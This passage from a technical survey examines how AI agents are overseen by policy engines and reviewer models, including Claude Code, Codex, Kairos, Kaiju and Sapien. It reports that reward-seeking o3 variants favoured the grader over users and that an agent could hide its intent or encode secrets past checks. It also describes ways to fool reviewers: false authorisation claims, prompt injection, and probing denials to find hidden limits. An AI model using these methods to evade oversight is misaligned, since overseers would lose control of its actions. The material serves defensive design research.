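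These reviewers had a sheet of verified facts, which a coding agent's reviewer usually lacks, but they had no tools to check a claim. Claude Code's classifier doesn't read the agent's claims, so the results are more relevant to Codex's reviewer, which does.

### When a claim loses its warning

Marking a claim as unverified helps only if the mark reaches the reviewer. In *Silence Is Endorsement*, Hu (2026) tested the effect of losing the mark. Eleven models judged actions such as giving a contractor access to company data, each accompanied by a note saying the action was authorised. When the note marked this claim as another agent's unverified assertion, Llama-3.1-8B approved 5% of the risky actions and DeepSeek-V4-Flash 6%. Without the mark, they approved 60% and 98.5%.

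Some models approved risky actions because of a claim of authorisation, even when the claim was marked as unverified. Qwen2.5-3B approved 4% of the risky actions when nobody claimed authorisation, and 99% when the note included a claim marked as unverified.

A mark can disappear without an attacker, because agent systems often condense long histories. In Hu's tests, models that shortened notes for later use lost the meaning of the mark in 36% to 90% of cases. Three reviewers approved at most 5% of the risky actions when the mark was intact, but between 57% and 81% after one model had summarised the note and another had shortened it.

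A better summariser preserved the warning's wording 98% of the time, but two reviewers still approved 43% and 48% of the risky actions. In the summaries Hu describes, the authorisation came first and the warning moved to the end, where it no longer clearly applied to the claim. Codex's reviewer also works from a compact transcript, so it could lose a warning in the same way, though Hu didn't test that reviewer.

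Most of these models are small and fairly old, and the mark made some of them more cautious without making them more accurate. Llama approved 70% of the safe requests without the mark and 40% with it. Hu recommends attaching a claim's status to the claim as a separate field that the reviewer reads directly, but didn't build such a system. LeanGuard's consent records similarly tie each confirmation to one exact action.

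### Evidence the agent can't write

An engine can look up the facts itself instead of judging which claims are true. Anthropic has moved in this direction since launch by giving the classifier the results of Claude Code's own checks, such as whether a repository is public or a command would discard unsaved work. These results restore some of the information the classifier lost when tool outputs were withheld from it, and it doesn't have to rely on the agent's account or read whatever web page the agent last opened.

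The records also need protection, because an agent that can edit them can create its own evidence. According to Anthropic, the classifier trusts the servers the project was set up to send code to. Before version 2.1.200, these included servers the agent had added during the session, but now the classifier trusts only those configured when the session began. Since version 2.1.205, it has also blocked changes to Claude Code's session transcripts, including the lines that Claude Code adds for its own checks.

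Unless the user's consent is on record, a person or a model still has to interpret the request, and these products usually use a model.

### Limiting what a mistaken reviewer can approve

A designer can also assume that the reviewer will sometimes be wrong and limit the damage. One way is to let the model only narrow what fixed rules already permit:

allow ⇔ the rules allow it ∧ the model allows it

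An agent cannot persuade a reviewer to allow what the rules forbid if the rules are applied first. In Anthropic's Claude Code, the harness applies deny rules before the classifier reviews an action. Hard denials give a weaker guarantee, because the classifier has to recognise that an action falls under one. Codex's reviewer can make exceptions to the sandbox, so a mistaken approval gives the agent access that the sandbox would otherwise have denied.

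Alternatively, the model can make its judgement before the agent proposes anything. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) describes a system in which Claude Sonnet 5 labels each tool when the system first discovers it. The labels cover the type of action, the sensitivity of the data and whether the tool has external effects. Fixed rules then use these labels to decide each call. If several rules match, the strictest applies. If no rule matches or a label is uncertain, the system asks the user.

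By the time the agent makes a call, there is nobody left for it to persuade. But the labels describe what a tool can do in general, not what a particular call does, so a harmless command and a destructive one sent through the same tool get the same treatment. A wrong label assigned with high confidence also triggers the wrong rule, with no prompt to catch the mistake.

Hempel, Loose and colleagues (2026), in *KAIROS*, give the model more freedom, but only over cases that the fixed policy leaves open. Kairos runs the agent in a virtual machine and checks every file change and network request that leaves it, whether it comes from a tool call or from a script the agent wrote. The fixed policy refuses whatever a rule forbids. It releases an action if the values that steer it, such as a recipient or a web address, come from a trusted source and the data may go to that destination. Everything else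 goes to a deciding model or a person:

allow ⇔ no rule forbids it ∧ (the policy vouches for it ∨ the deciding model releases it)

A request to an address the user named would pass automatically if it carries only public data. The same request to an address found in an email would go to the deciding model. Hempel and colleagues assume that this model is honest but may be wrong, and that attackers will try to persuade it through the content it has to read. Kairos gives the model the source of each value, such as the file an account number came from, rather than just labelling the value "untrusted", because a language model tends to treat that label as a verdict. If the model returns no answer or an unreadable one, Kairos blocks the action.

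Kairos can also postpone a decision until there is better evidence. Suppose a web page leads the agent to install a script that runs whenever someone saves a version of the code. Many projects use such scripts, so the policy can't tell whether this one is harmful. Kairos makes the change in a copy that only the agent sees and lets the agent continue. When the agent saves its work, the script runs and tries to send out a private key, but the policy blocks it. The deciding model can now see what the script does, and discards the script. If the agent needs the reply to a request, Kairos can't postpone the decision, so the model decides immediately.

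On AgentDojo, with GPT-4.1 as both the agent and the deciding model, Kairos cut the attack success rate from 47.0% to 2.7%. The agent completed 85.1% of harmless tasks, up from 82.7% without a defence. When Hempel and colleagues had Kairos refuse everything the policy didn't clearly allow, the attack success rate stayed about the same, but the agent completed only 42.7% of harmless tasks. In this test, letting a fallible model decide the uncertain cases roughly doubled the number of harmless tasks completed, with no measurable loss of security.

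The extra model calls added 17.7% to token use on harmless tasks and 33.6% under attack. The checks themselves took about two milliseconds per file operation and one per network request. Postponing decisions did more harm on AgentDyn, a set of open-ended tasks where later steps often depend on earlier ones. Under attack, the agent completed 37.1% of those tasks with Kairos, compared with a reported 55.5% without a defence.

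Attackers could still sometimes persuade the deciding model. When an attacker rewrote its planted text over six rounds, 8.8% of attacks succeeded, compared with 52.4% without a defence. The successful attacks targeted tasks in which the user had told the agent to follow a document, and the model treated the document's instructions as the user's. Sapien faces the same problem when it writes new rules from a web page that the user has asked the agent to follow.

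None of the policies in these tests contained a rule that forbids an action, because a rule written with a known attack in mind would have made Kairos look better than it is. The tests therefore didn't check the guarantee that the deciding model can't overturn a rule's refusal, which is based on the design. Hempel and colleagues also ran each configuration only once and used the benchmarks' simulated tools instead of the virtual machine.

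### An agent that hides its purpose

An agent with its own goal may not need to argue with the reviewer. OpenAI monitors Codex for attempts to game the reviewer, but Trębacz and colleagues warn that Auto-review does not protect against a model that strategically hides its intent. Such a model could submit a request that looks harmless, or stay inside the sandbox, where the reviewer does not check its actions. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, found that reinforcement learning without safety training made versions of OpenAI's o3 increasingly likely to favor what they believed their grader would reward over what users or developers wanted.

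Both companies see monitoring the agent's reasoning as a complement to reviewing its actions. Anthropic points out that the two catch different failures. The classifier may still block an action when the model conceals its reasoning, and the reasoning may reveal a model's purpose when its actions look innocent.

Kairos has a similar gap. Its checks on where a value came from assume that the agent doesn't deliberately disguise the value, for example by encoding a password before sending it. If the agent does, Hempel and colleagues guarantee only that nothing leaves the virtual machine until Kairos releases it, so Kairos could still release a disguised value without detecting it.

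## What does an engine that explains itself give away?

When an engine explains why it denied a call, the explanation helps an honest agent correct its next call, but it may also help an attacker who controls the agent find a call that the engine will allow. One response is to deny calls without giving reasons.

### The case for silence

Guerin and Guerin (2026), in *KAIJU*, describe an agent system that hides its policy engine from the language model. The model plans the task as a graph of tool calls, and a separate program runs them. Before each call, the program checks that

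tool ∈ scope ∧ impact ≤ ceiling ∧ clearance = allow

The scope is a list of tools the agent may use. The tool's author declares the impact as a number, such as 0 for reading, 1 for writing and 2 for deleting. The ceiling depends mainly on who or what started the task. Clearance comes from an outside service that decides whether the agent may access a particular resource. If an operator with a ceiling of 1 asks to delete a file, the engine blocks the deletion, and the model receives only a failure result for that step, as it would after a network fault.

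Guerin and Guerin argue that a model that sees its refusals can rephrase the command, switch tools or work out where the limits are. They cite a 2025 study by Nasr and colleagues in which attackers who adapted to a defence's visible behaviour beat all 12 defences tested, most of them more than 90% of the time. But those defences relied on training, prompts or filters, where rewording an attack can change the outcome. Kaiju's engine mostly compares numbers and lists, and rewording a request to a deletion tool doesn't lower its impact. The argument applies better to shell commands, because Kaiju estimates their impact by matching patterns in the text, and a model can avoid those patterns more easily if it knows what they are.

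Guerin and Guerin measured speed and task completion, not security. On ten complex queries, Kaiju's fastest version averaged 9.5 seconds and a conventional agent averaged 28.9. On 127 questions from GAIA, a benchmark of research questions, another version answered 15.7% correctly, compared with 12.6% for the conventional agent. Kaiju and the conventional agent ran behind the same engine, and no attacker took part. The claim that Kaiju leaves "no adaptive attack surface" is therefore based on its design, not on a test.

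The design still gives some information away. The planning model receives only the tools in scope, so the list reveals part of the policy. The model also learns that a call failed, and Kaiju then prompts a model to repair the plan by changing the call, choosing another tool or skipping the step. A prohibition can therefore start the search for a workaround that Guerin and Guerin want to prevent. The engine checks each new attempt, but the model has no reason to stop trying, and this part of the system has no way to request the user's permission.

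Ma and colleagues' small comparison of denial messages also gives little support for silent denials. After the first denial, agents made an average of 5.3 further tool calls when denials were silent and 4.3 when they came with a generic notice. But the planted instructions didn't adapt to the denials, so the test doesn't measure how well an attacker who studied them would do.

### What holds when the attacker has read the rules

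The usual reply is that if a limit fails once people know about it, it was already weak. A $100 cap, for example, stops a $500 payment whether or not the agent knows about the cap. Cryptographers follow a similar rule, known as Kerckhoffs's principle, that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key.

Sapien, the engine that writes a policy for each task, is a good test of this reply because it discloses so much. The agent reads the whole policy in advance, and each denial identifies the argument that failed and includes the condition's source code. For their worst-case security test, Tiffany and colleagues assumed that an attacker fully controls the agent and that every condition judged by a language model wrongly passes. They asked whether the policy permits any sequence of tool calls that achieves the attacker's goal.

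The researchers counted an attack as ruled out if the policy forbade a tool it needed. On AgentDojo, they counted an attack as successful if the policy allowed the benchmark's own version of it. They also gave a model the policy and the attacker's goal and had the model search for a permitted way to achieve it. They judged the remaining cases by hand. The table compares Sapien with the simpler engine that only lists the permitted tools for each task.

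| Attacks ruled out | Tool list | Sapien |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, 949 attacks, four models | 82.7–86.8% | 93.2–95.2% |
| Toolathlon, 40 attacks, four models | 22.5–35.0% | 62.5–85.0% |
| Toolathlon, 212 attacks, one model | 32.4% | 64.6% |

The tool list does fairly well on AgentDojo because many of its attacks need a tool that the user's task doesn't. On Toolathlon, Tiffany and colleagues wrote attacks that use the task's own tools and data, so a list that permits the task usually permits the attack too. Sapien can also restrict the calls' arguments and order.

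The test doesn't include an attacker who lacks the policy, so it can't show how much protection secrecy would add. But the remaining attacks suggest it would add little. More than 80% of them on each benchmark depended on meaning that fixed code can't check, usually in something the agent wrote. In one Toolathlon task, the user wants a summary of interview feedback, and the attacker wants a rejected candidate to appear as a strong hire. The policy has to let the agent write the summary, which it would write in an ordinary run anyway, so hiding the policy wouldn't stop this attack. In AgentDojo, 36% of the successful attacks had the same goal of getting the agent to output a particular sentence, which needs no tool call.

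Knowing the policy helps an attacker more when the policy is looser than it needs to be. Such policies accounted for 1.8% of the remaining attacks on AgentDojo and 16% on Toolathlon. Some specified which code repository the agent could change but not which file, so an attacker could alter other files in that repository. Keeping the policy secret might delay the discovery of such a gap, but tightening the policy would close it.

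The makers of the two main coding agents let users read their default rules. OpenAI publishes the default policy for Codex's reviewer with the program's source code, and Anthropic provides a command that prints Claude Code's built-in rules. But Anthropic restricts who can change them. Claude Code's classifier ignores rules in a project's own settings files, because a downloaded project could otherwise include rules that permit its own attack.

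Publishing the rules is riskier when a model makes the decision. An attacker who knows the criteria can write a request that appears to meet them, and an explained denial may name the one missing fact. In tests by Yao and colleagues, answering a denial with a made-up fact of this kind misled several reviewers far more often than pleading did. A reviewer that looks up the fact for itself can give the same explanation more safely, because the agent can't meet the condition just by claiming it holds.

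### How long a hidden limit stays hidden

Suppose an engine allows any payment up to a secret limit, which is a whole number of dollars from 1 to 1,024. The agent tries to pay $513. If the engine allows the payment, the limit is between 513 and 1,024, and if it refuses, the limit is between 1 and 512. Either way, 512 possibilities remain. Each further answer can halve the number again, so the agent needs

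log₂ 1,024 = 10

yes-or-no answers to find the limit. An explanation that states the limit gives it away in one refusal. Silence slows the search but doesn't prevent it, and a much wider range helps surprisingly little. With about a million possible limits, the agent would need 20 answers.

An engine that judges only real calls lets the approved ones run, so the search itself makes real payments. If the limit is $700, seven of the ten payments go through, for a total of $4,612. That does more harm than learning the exact limit would add, since knowing it only raises the largest possible payment from $513 to $700. The engine refuses the other three payments, never two in a row, so a retry limit of three consecutive refusals wouldn't stop the search. A cap on total spending would be more effective, and it would work even if the agent knew about it.

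Withholding the explanation protects much better when only one value works. Suppose a payment needs a confirmation code, and there are 1,024 possible codes. Each refusal rules out only one of them, so the agent may need up to 1,023 attempts to identify the code, or about 512 on average. A retry limit would normally stop it long before that. The engine can safely report that the code was wrong, but it can't safely reveal the right code, which is the key in Kerckhoffs's terms.

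### When the reason is the secret

A fact about a person can need the same protection as a code. Becker (2012), in *Information Flow in Trust Management Systems*, gives the example of a patient who may read an item in his medical record if it contains no confidential information about someone else. Even if the rule is sound, a refusal that gives this reason tells the patient that the item concerns another person, which may itself be confidential.

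Becker defines when an observer can be certain of such a fact. He treats the stored facts as part of the policy, and calls two policies equivalent for an observer if the parts the observer can read are the same and every request the observer can make gets the same answer. Then

a fact is detectable ⇔ it holds in every policy equivalent to the real one

A fact that isn't detectable is opaque. If the hospital refuses requests for several reasons, a bare denial leaves the patient unsure which one applies, so the information about the other person stays opaque. An explanation removes that doubt, but if the patient knows that only one reason is possible, a bare denial reveals just as much as an explanation would.

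Becker also considers a stricter standard, under which no answer may depend on a confidential fact unless the observer can already read it. He finds it too restrictive because it would forbid useful rules such as the hospital's.

Even without explanations, several answers can together reveal a fact that none of them reveals alone. Becker retells an example by Gurevich and Neeman about a parking service that accepts signed statements from the people who make requests. Alice asks to park and submits two statements. In the first, she consents to the parking rules if Bob is a secret agent. In the second, she accepts the service's word on whether he is. The service approves. Alice then repeats the request without the second statement, and the service refuses. She now knows that the service lists Bob as a secret agent. Security researchers call this a probing attack.

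Coding agents don't normally attach conditions like Alice's to their requests, but an agent can choose requests whose outcome depends on a private fact. Suppose an agent schedules shifts, and the engine denies any shift for an employee on medical leave. By proposing one employee after another, the agent could learn who may be on leave, even if the engine never gives a reason for a denial.

Becker's remedy changes the decision instead of the message. In his modified policy language, Alice's statement can depend on the service's information about Bob only if the service has said that Alice "can listen to" it. Without that permission, her condition fails whatever the records contain, so both requests get the same answer. *Information leakage in Datalog-based trust management systems* (Becker and Koleini, 2011) describes a procedure that checks whether a given set of requests could reveal confidential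 information in a policy. A developer could run this check before deployment, but it works on formal rules, not on a language model's judgement.

Kapadia, Sampemane and Campbell (2004), in *Know Why Your Access Was Denied*, had earlier looked for a compromise between full explanations and none. Their system, Know, has a second policy, called a meta-policy, that determines what its feedback may disclose about the access rules. Know represents those rules as a diagram of yes-or-no conditions, which it uses to find feedback that is both relevant and permitted. They focused on permissions that depend on changing circumstances, such as the time of day or the temperature of a room. With such a system, someone who can't enter a room in the evening might learn that it opens in the morning, but not which confidential conditions also apply.

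Partial feedback can leak information too. If the engine reports that "a confidential rule also applies" and there is only one such rule, the notice identifies it. By Becker's definition, the notice is safe only if several rules or facts could have produced it. Withholding a reason can also make the rest of the explanation useless. If every possible fix involves a hidden fact, the engine can do little more than refer the agent to someone who has access to that fact.

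### What to tell the agent, the user and the administrator

Amazon's cloud platform already shows some people more detail about a refusal than others. Some of its services return an encoded message with a refusal because, according to AWS's *DecodeAuthorizationMessage*, the details can include privileged information that the requester shouldn't see. Only someone with a separate permission can decode the message to find out whether a rule forbade the request or no rule allowed it, and to see the values the system used in its decision. A requester who can't read the message can still pass it to an administrator.

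AWS gives other details openly. Its errors have included the type of the denying policy since 2021, and in January 2026 AWS announced that they would also include the policy's identifier (*Enhanced access denied error messages with policy ARNs*, AWS 2026). The requester receives the identifier only if the request comes from the same account or organisation as the policy, and still needs permission to read the policy. An administrator can use the identifier to find the right policy directly instead of checking every policy of that type.

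Administrators need this detail because unexplained denials can also weaken security. Xu et al. (2017) found that system administrators often resolve access denials by granting too much access. Many of these mistakes came from trial and error, which Xu et al. attribute largely to inadequate feedback.

An agent should usually receive less than an administrator, because anything the engine returns enters the agent's context and may end up in an email, a file or a request to another service. A policy engine for agents could grade its answers like this:

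| Reason for the refusal | Agent | User | Administrator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple limit, such as a spending cap | The rule and the limit | The same, with the exact call | The full rule and the session's other calls |
| Private fact about another person | That it can't take this action, and whom to ask | The fact, if the user is entitled to know it | The rule, and the fact if the job requires it |
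| Suspected prompt injection | That it should return to the user's task | The suspicious text and its source | The same, with the detector's full result |

The user may be the person who shouldn't know the fact. For example, a bank's customer-service agent works with customers who have no right to see each other's records.

Current products adjust the detail of their answers to the recipient to some extent. Claude Code, for example, usually gives the agent only a rule's name but lets the user look up the exact command. Even Kaiju withholds explanations only from the model. In one of Guerin and Guerin's examples, the clearance service reports to the engine that a drone's destination is outside authorised airspace. The model never receives this reason, but people can follow the status of each step as it changes.

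A company's own rules may contain more private information than the published defaults. Anthropic encourages organisations to list the places where they keep personal data and the systems they consider sensitive, so that Claude Code's classifier can protect them. The list could also show an attacker where to look. Claude Code displays company-managed entries to users and can print all the rules in force, so a company should assume that its developers can read them. A denial that gives only the rule's name at least doesn't repeat the list to the agent.

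Logging helps detect probing, which may be visible only across many requests. In the search for the $700 limit, each payment could look ordinary, but together the amounts close in on one value. A log of refusals would contain only the attempts at $769, $705 and $701, so the log needs to include approved calls too.

Codex keeps transcripts of its reviewer's sessions by default. According to Anthropic, the script that developers can run after a Claude Code denial can also record the denied action's exact input. Claude Code's list of recent denials omits calls that were blocked because the classifier returned no verdict, so an investigator can't rely on that list alone. A person or program also has to review the logs. Access to them needs its own limits, because they may contain the private facts that the engine withheld from the agent.
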